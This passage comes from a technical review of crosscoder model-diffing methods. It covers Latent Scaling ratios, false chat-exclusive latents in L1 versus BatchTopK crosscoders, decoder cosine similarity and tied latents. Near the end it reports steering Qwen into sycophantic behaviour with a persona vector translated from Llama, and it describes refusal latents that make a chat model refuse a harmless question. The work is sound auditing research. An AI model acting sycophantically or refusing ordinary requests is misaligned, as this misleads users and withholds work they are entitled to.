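Suppose a latent has activation 1 on 100 tokens and a chat vector of length 1, and the chat model has the concept at full strength on all 100. If the base model has the concept at full strength on 30 of these tokens and not at all on the other 70, the sum in the numerator is 30 and the sum in the denominator is 100. This gives $\beta^{\text{base}}=0.3$, $\beta^{\text{chat}}=1$ and $\nu=0.3$.

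Now suppose the base model has the concept on all 100 tokens, but at 30% of full strength. The numerator is again 30, so $\nu$ is again 0.3. Half strength on 60 tokens would give the same value. Minder and colleagues show more generally that when activations are all 0 or 1, $\beta$ equals the concept's strength multiplied by the probability that it is present when the latent is active.

In the first case, chat-tuning made the model use an existing concept in new places, and in the second it made a faint concept stronger. An auditor could tell the two apart by plotting $d^{\text{chat}}\cdot y_i$ for the base model, since the values would cluster at 0 and 1 in the first case and at 0.3 in the second.

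The weighting by activation can also change $\nu$ substantially. For a latent with activation 10 on ten tokens and activation 1 on ninety, $\nu$ is $1{,}000/1{,}090$, or 0.92, if the base model matches the chat model only on the ten strong tokens, and 0.08 if it matches only on the ninety weak ones. This weighting makes sense if the strongest activations are the ones that express the concept, but the base model may still have the concept on most of the latent's tokens when $\nu$ is near 0.

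Tokens where the latent is inactive have no effect on $\beta$, so $\nu$ is still 0 if the base model uses the same direction on other text. Latent Scaling therefore can't distinguish a new concept from an old one used in new contexts any better than decoder norms can.

To check the method, Minder and colleagues measured how much each fit reduced the squared error, and found that the ratio of the base model's reduction to the chat model's correlates strongly with $\nu$. This is weak support, because each fit reduces the squared error by exactly $\beta^2\|d^{\text{chat}}\|^2\sum_i f_i^2$, so the ratio must equal $\nu^2$. Expressing each reduction as a percentage only multiplies the ratio by a factor that hardly varies between latents.

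### The error ratio and the reconstruction ratio

Minder and colleagues split each activation into the crosscoder's reconstruction and the remaining error. They fit $\beta$ to each part instead of to the raw activation, and compute a ratio for each. They do this because a latent can falsely appear exclusive in two ways, and each leaves the concept in a different part.

The error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ detects Complete Shrinkage, where the concept ends up in the base model's reconstruction error. For this ratio, $y_i$ is the error left when the crosscoder reconstructs the activation without the latent being tested. This puts the latent's contribution back into the chat error, so $\beta^{\varepsilon,\text{chat}}$ should be about 1 and serves as a reference for $\beta^{\varepsilon,\text{base}}$.

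The reconstruction ratio $\nu^{r}$ detects Latent Decoupling, where other latents reconstruct the concept for the base model. Here $y_i$ is the crosscoder's full reconstruction of the activation.

The examples of shrinkage and decoupling from the previous section show why both ratios are necessary. In one example, a concept with strengths of 0.3 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model had decoder norms of 0.1 and 0. The base error contains the whole 0.15, which is 1.5 times the length of the chat vector. The chat error, calculated without the latent, contains the whole 0.3, which is 3 times that length. Dividing 1.5 by 3 gives an error ratio of 0.5, which is the true ratio of the strengths, because dividing by the chat scale cancels the shrinkage of the chat vector.

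| Situation | Error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ | Reconstruction ratio $\nu^{r}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chat model has the concept | 0 | 0 |
| Strengths 1.0 and 0.15, base vector shrunk to zero | 0.15 | 0 |
| Strengths 0.3 and 0.15, base vector shrunk to zero | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chat-only latent with a base-only twin on the same tokens | 0 | 1 |
| Chat-only latent on 800 tokens, with a base-only twin active on 600 of them | 0 | 0.75 |
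| Ordinary shared latent | 1 | 1 |

These values assume that nothing else in $y_i$ points along the latent's direction. In practice a reconstruction is a sum of about a hundred latents, and some of them have directions similar to the one under test and are active on the same tokens. Suppose they add an amount $x$ to $\beta$ in both models. If the base model really has the concept at a fraction $s$ of its chat strength, the ratio becomes

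$$\nu=\frac{s+x}{1+x}.$$

A concept that the base model lacks entirely gets $\nu=0.23$ when $x=0.3$ and $\nu=0.5$ when $x=1$. Positive overlap pulls every latent's ratio towards 1, which makes exclusive latents look shared. Negative overlap pushes the ratio away from 1. With $s=0.3$ and $x=-0.2$, for example, it falls to 0.125.

Minder and colleagues expect some of this, and write that even chat-specific latents should have nonzero reconstruction ratios. That is presumably why their criteria for a chat-specific latent allow a reconstruction ratio up to 0.5 but an error ratio only up to 0.2. The error should contain less overlap because it already excludes the other latents' contributions. They also discarded latents with a negative base scale (46 for the reconstruction and one for the error in the L1 crosscoder) and attribute the negative scales to complicated interactions between latents.

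### How many exclusive latents fail?

For calibration, Minder and colleagues computed both ratios for a sample of shared latents. In the L1 crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, the reconstruction ratios of the chat-only latents overlap considerably with those of the shared latents, and the error ratios reach about 0.5. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the reconstruction ratios of the two groups don't overlap, and the error ratios are close to zero.

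They then counted false exclusive latents in all five of their model pairs, calling a latent false if its $\nu$ was above 0.6. They treat this $\nu$ as the reconstruction ratio when discussing the results.

| Pair | L1: exclusive to fine-tuned model | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive to fine-tuned model | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
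| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | None to test |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | None to test |

The L1 crosscoder does worst where fine-tuning was narrowest. One would expect this if the L1 penalty produces some false exclusive latents in any pair of models and narrow fine-tuning adds few real ones.

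Minder and colleagues list the BatchTopK false rate as 0% for the medical and reasoning pairs, but this rate is meaningless because there were no latents to test. The lack of such latents also does not show that nothing changed between the models. Kassem and colleagues ran ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on their ten narrowly fine-tuned models and counted a success when they recovered a latent that steered the trained behaviour. The crosscoders succeeded on five of the ten models with 200 active latents per token and on four with 400. Their own modified crosscoder succeeded on all ten.

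The L1 results depend on the choice of 0.6 as the cutoff. Minder and colleagues report that an L1 latent for complex ethical questions has a reconstruction ratio of 0.590 and ranks 901st of the 3,176 chat-only latents. About 900 latents therefore lie below 0.59, while about 1,040 are not above 0.6. Lowering the cutoff by 0.01 would raise the false share from 67% to at least 70%, because many latents have ratios close to 0.6.

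The same latent has an error ratio of 0.197, which ranks 404th. So only about 13% of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents have an error ratio below 0.2, the threshold Minder and colleagues require elsewhere, and at least 87% fail their full definition of chat-specific. By contrast, the ranks they list for BatchTopK latents imply that at least 125 of the 134 meet the full definition.

Comparing chat-only latents directly with shared ones gives a much lower figure. In the independent L1 crosscoder by Kissane and colleagues, 17.7% of the chat-only latents have reconstruction ratios within the range that covers the middle 95% of shared latents, and only 1.1% are within the middle 50%. Minder and colleagues describe the overlap in their own L1 crosscoder as similar. So most "false" chat-only latents don't look like typical shared latents. A latent with a ratio of 0.65 represents something the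 base model also has to a lesser degree, so neither "exclusive" nor "shared" describes it well.

The comparison between the two training rules is more robust than these percentages because it doesn't depend on a single cutoff. Minder and colleagues counted the latents with both ratios below cutoffs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma, the L1 crosscoder has 13, 201, 982 and 2,970 such latents at these cutoffs, and the BatchTopK crosscoder has 301, 979, 2,035 and 3,269. BatchTopK has more at every cutoff in all five pairs, except the reasoning pair at 0.2, where neither crosscoder has any.

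Latent Scaling also helps to explain why exclusive latents in L1 crosscoders are active so often. Among the L1 latents for Gemma, the error ratio rises with how often a latent is active, with a rank correlation of 0.83, and the reconstruction ratio does too, with a correlation of 0.46. Minder and colleagues found no such correlation in the BatchTopK crosscoder. An auditor who starts with the most frequently active latents in an L1 crosscoder's outer groups would therefore start with the ones most likely to be falsely classified as exclusive.

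### What the BatchTopK correlations show

For the BatchTopK crosscoder, Minder and colleagues report that $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ has a correlation of 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. These are presumably absolute values, since a high $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ should go with a low $\nu$. They conclude that the decoder-norm ratio is a valid proxy for chat-specificity under BatchTopK.

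The higher correlation is less impressive than it looks. Without a norm penalty, training moves the base decoder vector towards its least-squares value, and the error ratio uses the same average of activation times base error. Substituting one into the other gives

$$\nu^{\varepsilon}\approx\frac{\|d^{\text{base}}\|}{\|d^{\text{chat}}\|}\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the latent's two decoder vectors. For a well-trained BatchTopK crosscoder, then, the error ratio is approximately the ratio of the norms multiplied by a cosine. It has to correlate with $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$, which is another function of the same norms. And since a chat-only latent's base vector is at most a fifth as long as its chat vector, its error ratio can hardly exceed 0.2.

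The individual latents that Minder and colleagues list fit this. All 15 of their interpretable BatchTopK latents have error ratios between $-0.10$ and 0.025, and each error ratio is at least as close to zero as the latent's norm ratio. The low error ratios confirm that BatchTopK training leaves little of these concepts in the base error, as its designers intended, but they aren't a second, independent measurement of whether the base model has the concept.

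The reconstruction ratio is closer to one, because it depends on what all the other latents contribute to the base model. Its correlation of 0.73 is therefore better evidence for the proxy, though it leaves nearly half of the variation in the ratio unexplained. In an L1 crosscoder, both ratios add information because the penalty moves the norms away from their least-squares values.

### Are the surviving latents easier to interpret?

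If false exclusive latents are by-products of training, they should be harder to interpret than true ones. Minder and colleagues tested this with an automated method:

1. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, ten texts from each third of a latent's activation range and had it write an explanation of the latent.
2. They collected ten new texts from each third, along with texts on similar subjects where the latent is inactive.
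3. They scored how well the explanation picked out the texts where the latent is active.

The task is harder with texts on similar subjects than with the usual random texts. An explanation such as "medical questions" would fail if the latent responds only to some medical questions.

In the L1 crosscoder, the chat-only latents with the highest ratios scored much lower than the rest. The BatchTopK latents scored about equally well whatever their ratios, and the latents with the lowest ratios scored similarly in both crosscoders. So the L1 crosscoder learns good chat-specific latents, but its decoder norms don't separate them from the others.

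The comparison used the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$, most of which are not exclusive by the 0.9 cutoff. It shows that latents leaning towards the chat model in a BatchTopK crosscoder are generally interpretable, but the flat scores across the range of $\nu$ suggest that exclusivity is not the reason.

Minder and colleagues also inspected some of the 134 exclusive latents by hand. Several concern refusals of different kinds. One latent reaches an activation of 76 on a request for bomb-making instructions but stays at 0 on a remark disliking French people. Another latent's activations on the same two prompts are 0 and 48. When the researchers added either latent's vector to the chat model's activations on a harmless question about making cheese, the model began by refusing but then answered the question. It cited safety and complexity with the first latent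 and warned about stereotypes with the second, though they had to add the second at five times its normal maximum strength.

### Do the latents account for the chat model's behaviour?

The comparison of higher and lower halves in the discussion of cutoffs came from an experiment with hybrid activations. For a chosen set of latents $S$, Minder and colleagues built the hybrid

$$h_S(x)=h^{\text{base}}(x)+\sum_{j\in S}f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}},$$

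and ran it through the later layers of the chat model. They measured the gap to the unmodified chat model's predictions by the KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every possible next token and grows as the probabilities differ.

They did this on 512 chats with responses written by the chat model and measured the divergence over whole responses and over the second to tenth tokens. With no latents added, the divergence was more than three times as large on these early tokens as over whole responses. This agrees with earlier findings that chat-tuning changes the opening of a response most.

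Ranking by $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ identified the latents that matter in the BatchTopK crosscoder (50% of the gap against 6% on early tokens) but not in the L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues also ranked the 3,176 L1 latents by Latent Scaling, adding each latent's ranks on the two ratios. This ranking did identify the L1 latents that matter, and its better-ranked half nearly matched the better-ranked BatchTopK half on early tokens. The L1 crosscoder showed the same pattern on 700,000 tokens of other chats.

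Arithmetic shows why Latent Scaling should succeed here. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and strength $s$ in the base model. The base activation then starts with an error of $1-s$. Adding the latent's full chat contribution raises the strength to $1+s$, an error of $s$, so the addition helps only if $s$ is below 0.5. A false exclusive latent with $s=0.75$ therefore makes the hybrid worse. So the experiment tests whether the concept is already in the base activations, and the L1 result is evidence that $\nu$ detects this where the norms do not.

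The same arithmetic makes the BatchTopK contrast less surprising. Most of the BatchTopK latents in this comparison have base vectors more than a fifth as long as their chat vectors. At a $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ of 0.7, the base vector is 60% as long as the chat vector. If the two vectors point the same way, adding the full chat contribution overshoots. If Minder and colleagues used the formula as printed, some of the lower half's poor result comes from counting the base model's contribution twice. Adding only the difference between the chat and base contributions would be a fairer test of how much these latents matter.

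The hybrid also contains more than a base activation and some fixed vectors. The encoder computes $f_j(x)$ from both models' activations, so each added latent brings information about the chat model's activation on that token. The result shows how much of the difference between the models the latents carry, but a base model with access to the same vectors might not be able to reproduce it.

### Template tokens

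In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on chat-template tokens, and 67% have at least a third of their activations there. Most L1 latents with low ratios are also active mainly on these tokens.

To test how much the template tokens matter, Minder and colleagues used the chat model's true activations on those tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. This worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the most chat-specific half of the latents. Much of what the latents contribute may therefore come from a few positions in each chat.

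This makes a low $\nu$ harder to interpret. A base model has presumably had little or no training on the markers, so its activations there may lack concepts that it represents well in ordinary text. For example, about half of the activations of a latent for summarisation requests are on template tokens. Its low ratios could mean that the base model has no concept of such a request, or only that it doesn't gather the information at a marker. Computing $\nu$ separately for template tokens and ordinary text would help distinguish these explanations.

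### What the dictionary leaves out

Latent Scaling can only test latents that the crosscoder has learned. To measure how much of the gap those latents account for, Minder and colleagues replaced the entire base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction while keeping the base model's error. This closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% on early tokens, with almost no difference between the two crosscoders.

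They also did the reverse, combining the base reconstruction with the chat model's error. Over whole responses this worked slightly better than replacing the reconstruction, while on early tokens it did more than twice as badly. Both crosscoders thus capture how the chat model opens a response much better than how it continues. (The two percentages can add up to more than 100 because the later layers don't respond to the two parts independently.)

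### Latent Scaling without a crosscoder

The formula for $\beta$ doesn't require a second decoder vector, so Dumas and colleagues applied Latent Scaling to ordinary sparse autoencoders, fitting $\beta$ to the raw activations of each model. Since $\beta$ is linear in $y_i$, the scale for a raw activation is the scale for the reconstruction plus the scale for the remaining error. A single ratio can measure how specific a latent is, but it can't show whether a latent failed because of shrinkage or decoupling. Dumas and colleagues called a latent chat-specific if its $\nu$ was 0.3 or less, another cutoff chosen by hand.

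Dumas and colleagues repeated the hybrid experiment using only latents with $\nu$ below a cutoff. With cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.6, the latents from the crosscoder and from an autoencoder trained on the chat model closed about 10 to 20% of the gap. Those from an autoencoder trained on the difference between the two models' activations closed about 40 to 60%. That autoencoder had many more latents below the cutoffs, so they also trained one with only 2,304 latents, and it still closed 37% and 55% of the gap.

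The method failed on an autoencoder trained on the base model. Dumas and colleagues computed its latents' activations from the chat model and selected the latents with a low $\nu$, but couldn't interpret them. The possible causes they suggest include interference from template tokens, a base autoencoder that was too small or insufficiently trained, and a difference between the base and chat models too large for the approach.

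## What does it mean when a shared latent points in different directions in the two models?

A shared latent's two decoder vectors have similar lengths but can point in different directions. When they do, the latent adds vectors with different directions to the base and chat models' reconstructions, even though its relative decoder norm is close to 0.5.

Decoder cosine similarity measures the angle $\theta$ between the two vectors:

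$$\cos\theta=\frac{d^{\text{base}}\cdot d^{\text{chat}}}{\|d^{\text{base}}\|\,\|d^{\text{chat}}\|}.$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and $-1$ when they are opposite. The formula divides out the lengths, which are all that the norm ratio uses, so any norm ratio can occur with any cosine. How far apart the two vectors are depends on both. With $a$ and $b$ for the chat and base norms,

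$$\|d^{\text{chat}}-d^{\text{base}}\|^2=a^2+b^2-2ab\cos\theta.$$

If two vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, $R$ is exactly 0.5, but the squared length of their difference is $2-1.6=0.4$, so the difference is 63% as long as either vector. The table shows the results of the same calculation for other cosines. Its last column gives the $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ of a latent whose vectors point in the same direction but whose difference is the same fraction of the longer vector's length.

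| Cosine, equal norms | Angle | Difference as a fraction of either vector | $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ for an equal difference in length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 11° | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 37° | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 90° | 1.41 | None |
| $-1$ | 180° | 2.00 | None |

The shared band that Minder and colleagues use allows one decoder vector to be up to 20% shorter than the other. If the two vectors have equal norms, the length of their difference is within 20% of that norm only when their cosine similarity is at least 0.98. At a cosine similarity of 0.5, the difference is as large as it would be if the base model's vector were zero.

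Low cosines need to be compared with the cosine expected by chance. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have an average cosine of 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. This is about 0.02 for Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, so even a cosine of 0.2 is about ten standard deviations above the mean. But real decoder vectors are concentrated in the directions where activations vary most, so they are similar by chance more often than random directions are. A better baseline would be the cosine between each latent's base vector and the chat vector of some other latent.

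### How many shared latents diverge?

In their comparison of Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, Lindsey and colleagues found that almost all shared latents had closely aligned vectors, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or even negative. These are less than 1% of the dictionary, but each model had only between four and five thousand exclusive latents, so an auditor who read only those would miss a group of comparable size. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the poorly aligned latents are concepts from the base model that the fine-tuned model uses in a new way, but say that they did not look into this in depth.

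In smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that the cosines peaked near 1 and spread broadly down to negative values. Unlike the exclusive latents, shared latents with a low cosine often responded only in specific contexts and tended to be single-token, which presumably means each responds to one particular token.

For Gemma 2 2B, the answer depends heavily on the training rule. Minder and colleagues report that 90% of the shared latents in their L1 crosscoder have a cosine above 0.9, compared with 61% in their BatchTopK crosscoder. They describe the alignment as consistently high in both, which seems generous for BatchTopK. Converted into counts, the percentages look like this:

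| Crosscoder | Shared latents | Cosine of 0.9 or less | Exclusive latents, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 53,569 | About 5,400 | 4,613 |
| BatchTopK | 62,373 | About 24,300 | 139 |

The BatchTopK crosscoder, whose norms are more trustworthy, has about 175 shared latents with a noticeable change of direction for every exclusive latent. This ratio doesn't measure how large the changes are, because the 24,300 latents that change direction could include many at 0.88 and few at 0.2.

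The reason for the gap between the training rules is unclear. Merging could explain only a small part of it. If a concept that only the base model has and a concept that only the chat model has are always active on the same tokens, a crosscoder can represent them with two exclusive latents or with one merged latent that has two unrelated vectors. The L1 penalty is the same either way, while BatchTopK favours the merged latent. But even if every base-only latent in the L1 crosscoder had merged with a chat-only one, that would add only 1,437 divergent latents, and the gap is about 19,000. Dead latents, whose two vectors would stay identical, don't explain the gap either, because removing all of them from the L1 count would only lower the L1 figure from 90% to about 89%.

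For exclusive latents, the cosine between the two decoder vectors means little, because one of the vectors has almost no length and small errors in training can turn it in any direction.

The angle also affects Latent Scaling, because the error ratio of a BatchTopK latent is approximately its norm ratio multiplied by the cosine. A latent with equal norms and perpendicular vectors therefore has an error ratio of about 0, as does a latent for a concept that only the chat model has. This may explain some of the latents in Gemma that look chat-specific by Latent Scaling but fail the norm cutoff. For instance, if the base vector is half as long as the chat vector, an error ratio below 0.2 requires a cosine below 0.4.

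### Four explanations for a low cosine

*The models use the same concept differently.* Later layers read the residual stream through dot products. A latent with activation $f$ and decoder vector $d$ contributes $f\,(w\cdot d)$ to what a later component with reading vector $w$ computes. When fine-tuning rotates $d$ but not $w$, the concept stops affecting some components and starts affecting others. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that this is the explanation, and an auditor would want to know about every such case.

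*The representation and the later layers rotated together.* Let $Q$ be a rotation that turns $d$ into $Qd$ and every reading vector $w$ into $Qw$. Rotations preserve dot products, so $Qw\cdot Qd=w\cdot d$. The later layers therefore compute the same thing, and the models behave identically even though the cosine between $d$ and $Qd$ may be low.

A concept's direction can change while the concept persists. In the crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues trained across the layers of a single model, most latents had directions much more stable than chance would produce, but these still drifted substantially, even through layers where the latents' norms stayed high. One example latent persists through the whole model while its direction changes rapidly. Such a change seems less likely between a base model and its fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning would have to adjust every component that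 reads the concept to match the new direction, for no benefit.

*Two different concepts are active on the same tokens.* As Lindsey and colleagues explain, a crosscoder treats something as one feature if it is active on the same data in both models, even if its direction differs between them. A latent that is active on medical questions could therefore reconstruct the subject of medicine in the base model and an intention to recommend a doctor in the chat model. The label "shared" would then cover two different concepts that are active on the same tokens.

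A milder version may be more common. Suppose both models represent a concept $u$ at strength 1, and the chat model adds a new concept $v$, in a perpendicular direction at strength 0.7, always on the same tokens. The chat vector is then $u+0.7v$, which has length 1.22 and a cosine of 0.82 with the base vector. $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ is 0.59, inside the shared band. Training with either rule favours this single latent over a shared latent for $u$ and a chat-only latent for $v$. The L1 penalty is proportional to 2.22 instead of 2.7, and BatchTopK needs one activation instead of two. A concept that is new to the chat model can therefore be encoded in a latent that is classified as shared.

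The single-token latents of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues are good candidates for this. If a latent is active on only one token in one kind of context, its decoder vectors fit whatever the other latents leave unexplained there, which can be several things at once.

*The vectors are poorly determined.* A latent that is rarely active gives training little to work with. As a simplification, treat each decoder vector as an average over the $n$ tokens where the latent is active, with the true vector of length 1 the same in both models. On each token, the activation also contains unrelated material whose squared length is $\sigma^2$. Averaging reduces this to $\sigma^2/n$. If the unrelated material has a correlation of $\rho$ between the models, the expected cosine is roughly

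$$\frac{1+\rho\,\sigma^2/n}{1+\sigma^2/n}.$$

With $\sigma^2=50$ and no correlation, 50 tokens give a cosine of 0.5 and 5,000 tokens give 0.99. But a base model and its fine-tuned version process the same text similarly, so errors will tend to push both vectors in the same direction. At $\rho=0.9$, 50 tokens give 0.95. Minder and colleagues trained on 200 million tokens, so a latent with 50 active tokens fires on one token in four million. The two decoders also start with identical weights, which pushes the cosines of rarely trained latents towards 1. Trained vectors are noisier than this average because the most recent batches count for more, but this kind of noise probably doesn't account for most of the 24,300 latents in Gemma. It is a more serious concern for separately trained models, whose errors have less in common.

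### What the toy rotation experiment shows

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used their toy model to test the reading of low-cosine latents as "same features, used differently". They rotated the shared factors between the two imaginary models and found that larger rotations shifted the distribution of decoder cosines lower, which they take as support for this reading.

In the experiment, the crosscoder could have represented each rotated factor with one exclusive latent per model without increasing the L1 penalty. The falling cosines among its shared latents show that it instead used shared latents for at least many of these factors, and that their decoder vectors reflected the rotation. A concept's rotation between the models can therefore show up as a low cosine between a shared latent's two decoder vectors.

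The toy model can't show that the two models use the concept differently, because it only generates activations and has no later layers that could use them. A rotation that changes a model's behaviour would produce the same activations, crosscoder and histogram as one that the later layers undo. The experiment also doesn't rule out the other two explanations, because a low cosine can have several causes and the toy model contained only the one its designers put in. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues acknowledge at the end of their note that it remains a challenge to establish whether crosscoder features reflect real differences in mechanism or more superficial differences in representation.

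### Tests that could separate the explanations

Steering could distinguish some of them. A swap-and-steer test for one latent would work as follows:

1. Scale the two decoder vectors to the same length, so that neither has a stronger effect merely because it is longer.
2. Add the base vector to the base model's activations and the chat vector to the chat model's, on the same prompts, and compare what happens.
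3. Add the base vector to the chat model and the chat vector to the base model, and compare again.

Judging steered text by eye is slow and somewhat subjective. An output-effect test gives a numerical comparison instead. It measures how much each model's own vector raises or lowers the score of every possible next token, averages these changes over many prompts, and correlates the two resulting lists. The models must share a vocabulary, but their activations need not have anything in common. Because a base model and a chat model respond a little differently to everything, the correlation should be compared with those for latents with a cosine above 0.9.

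Steering alone can't distinguish one concept with a new use from two concepts that are active together, because in either case it should have different effects in the two models. To tell them apart, one can take text where the latent is inactive and project the base model's activations onto the base vector and the chat model's activations onto the chat vector. The two projections should still rise and fall together, for instance on weak or borderline examples, if the vectors represent one concept, and should vary separately if they represent two.

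| Explanation | Effects of each vector in its own model | Base vector added to the chat model | Measurements on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept, used differently | Different | Resembles its effect in the base model | Move together |
| Representation and later layers rotated | Same | Weak or unrelated effect | Move together |
| Two concepts active together | Different | Resembles its effect in the base model | Come apart |
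| Poorly determined vectors | Weak or erratic | Weak or erratic | Little relation |

These predictions apply to clean cases, but real latents will often be mixtures, like the chat vector above that combined an old concept with a new one. For a mixture, it would help to split the chat vector into components parallel and perpendicular to the base vector, and to steer with each separately.

It is simpler to test whether noise explains the low cosine between a latent's base and chat vectors. A researcher can fit the chat vector twice, on separate samples of text, and compute the cosine between the two fits. If that cosine is no higher than the one between the chat and base vectors, noise is enough to explain the difference between the models.

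Nobody appears to have published these tests for low-cosine shared latents in a base model and its fine-tuned version. Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with the chat vectors of chat-only latents, and they selected latents for their hybrid activations by how chat-specific they were, so neither experiment tested low-cosine shared latents specifically. They write that they left shared latents "relatively unexplored" and that these probably capture important differences. For now, the idea that a low cosine marks a new use of an old concept is a reasonable guess.

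### Cosines need a common coordinate system

All of this assumes that directions in the two models can be compared, but the individual dimensions of a residual stream have no fixed meaning. Rotating all of a model's activations, along with the weights that read and write them, would leave its outputs unchanged (after a small adjustment to the normalisation layers) but would change every decoder cosine with another model.

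Nothing makes two models trained from different random weights use the same coordinates. Even if they represent a concept in the same way, their two directions for it should have a cosine near zero. If the models differ in width, the cosine is undefined. This is true of one of the pairs that Jiralerspong and Bricken compared, where one model has 4,096 dimensions and the other 2,880.

A fine-tuned model inherits the base model's coordinates and appears to mostly keep them. The directions of shared latents could not align so strongly in Claude 3 Sonnet if fine-tuning had rotated everything. Lindsey and colleagues also cite earlier work in which sparse autoencoders trained on a base model largely still worked on its fine-tuned versions.

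If there is doubt, one can estimate the rotation from half the shared latents by finding the single rotation $Q$ that brings their base decoder vectors closest to their chat decoder vectors. One then computes the cosine between $Qd^{\text{base}}$ and $d^{\text{chat}}$ for the other half. This correction removes any rotation common to the whole model, so the latents that still have low cosines are those that moved relative to the rest. The test uses the other half because a rotation in thousands of dimensions can fit some of the noise in the latents used to find it.

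### A mixture-of-experts model and a dense model

Chaudhari and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one that they had trained separately. Both had five layers and used the same number of parameters per token. Both made two passes over about a billion tokens of text, split equally among scientific papers, code and simple English stories. The mixture-of-experts model had an extra loss term to spread the work evenly among its experts. Chaudhari and colleagues then trained a crosscoder on the outputs of the third layer and counted latents with $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ between 0.3 and 0.7 as shared.

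Chaudhari and colleagues found that many latents in a standard crosscoder were classified as shared even though the cosine between their decoder vectors was near zero. They support this with a histogram of the cosines, but its caption doesn't specify which of their crosscoders it describes. They conclude that when two models' activations are very different, the standard training objective makes the models appear to share more structure than they do.

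The two models learned their coordinates independently, so we would expect near-zero cosines between a shared latent's two decoder directions even if every shared latent were a perfect match. Bad matches could also produce near-zero cosines, so we can't distinguish the two cases from the cosines alone. We could test this by fitting a rotation between the two models' decoder directions on half of the shared latents and applying it to the other half. If the cosines of the held-out latents rose well above zero, that would indicate that the standard crosscoder had found real correspondences.

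To fix this, they added the reserved shared latents of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, whose decoder vectors are tied, meaning identical in both models. The reduced penalty that had worked for tied latents in the Claude models left too many latents active here and gave poor reconstructions. A penalty about 0.7 times the normal one worked better. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute this to the greater difference between two models trained from scratch. Tied vectors may also be the wrong constraint here, because they require both models to represent a concept in the same direction even though the models have no common coordinates.

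Combining tied latents with BatchTopK gave the best results. This crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance and had 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 dense-only latents and 910 latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model. The tied latents had cosines of about 1 by construction. The other latents in the shared range still didn't align, and some had cosines close to $-1$.

The values near $-1$ are strange. Independent coordinates should give cosines near 0, and chance would practically never make two long vectors exactly opposite. The tied latents may be the cause. Suppose the two models need the vectors $p$ and $q$ for the same concept. A tied latent can supply the average, $(p+q)/2$, to both. A second latent can then correct it:

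$$p=\frac{p+q}{2}+\frac{p-q}{2},\qquad q=\frac{p+q}{2}-\frac{p-q}{2}.$$

The correcting latent has the vector $(p-q)/2$ in one model and its opposite in the other, so its norms are equal and its cosine is $-1$. Chaudhari and colleagues don't propose this explanation, and testing it would require checking whether each opposed latent is active together with a tied one. If it is right, tying latents creates latents that represent only a difference between the models, even though their norm ratio has the most shared value possible. The same could happen in a comparison of a base model with its fine-tuned version, where a search by relative decoder norm would rank these latents last.

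### Moving persona vectors from Llama to Qwen

Steering might show whether the shared latents of separately trained models match, if cosines can't. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They designed a crosscoder that reserves 5% of its latents for each model and shares the rest between them.

They began with three persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that make it behave in a certain way when added. The three were for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic behaviour, and a method that involves no sparse dictionary had produced them from Llama. To translate such a vector $v$ for Qwen, they took these steps:

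1. Compute the cosine between $v$ and the Llama decoder vector of every shared latent.
2. Keep the $n$ latents with the highest cosines.
3. Average the Qwen decoder vectors of those latents, weighting each by its cosine from step 1:

$$v^{\text{Qwen}}=\frac{\sum_i \cos\left(v,d_i^{\text{Llama}}\right)d_i^{\text{Qwen}}}{\sum_i \cos\left(v,d_i^{\text{Llama}}\right)}.$$

The procedure never compares a Llama direction with a Qwen direction. The only link between the models is that each latent's two vectors share an activation.

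Jiralerspong and Bricken also checked that the persona vectors weren't already in the dictionary. The highest cosine with any of the 131,072 Llama decoder vectors was 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination. For a random direction in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, the highest would be about 0.07, so the dictionary contains related latents. But even for sycophancy, the closest latent accounts for only 14% of the vector's squared length, so a successful translation has to use several latents.

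When Jiralerspong and Bricken added the translated sycophancy vector to Qwen, it became sycophantic in a way they describe as strikingly similar to the original vector's effect on Llama. So two models can represent the same concept with different directions, and a crosscoder can find the correspondence from activity alone. In their toy model, the concept vectors of one imaginary model pass through a random linear map and a shift. This leaves almost no resemblance between a shared concept's two directions, but the crosscoders still learned the shared concepts.

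The transfer is evidence about groups of latents, because a weighted average can work even if a few of its latents pair unrelated concepts. The contributions of those latents partly cancel, while those of the well-matched latents add up. To judge individual latents, Jiralerspong and Bricken use a score based on a separately trained linear map between the models.

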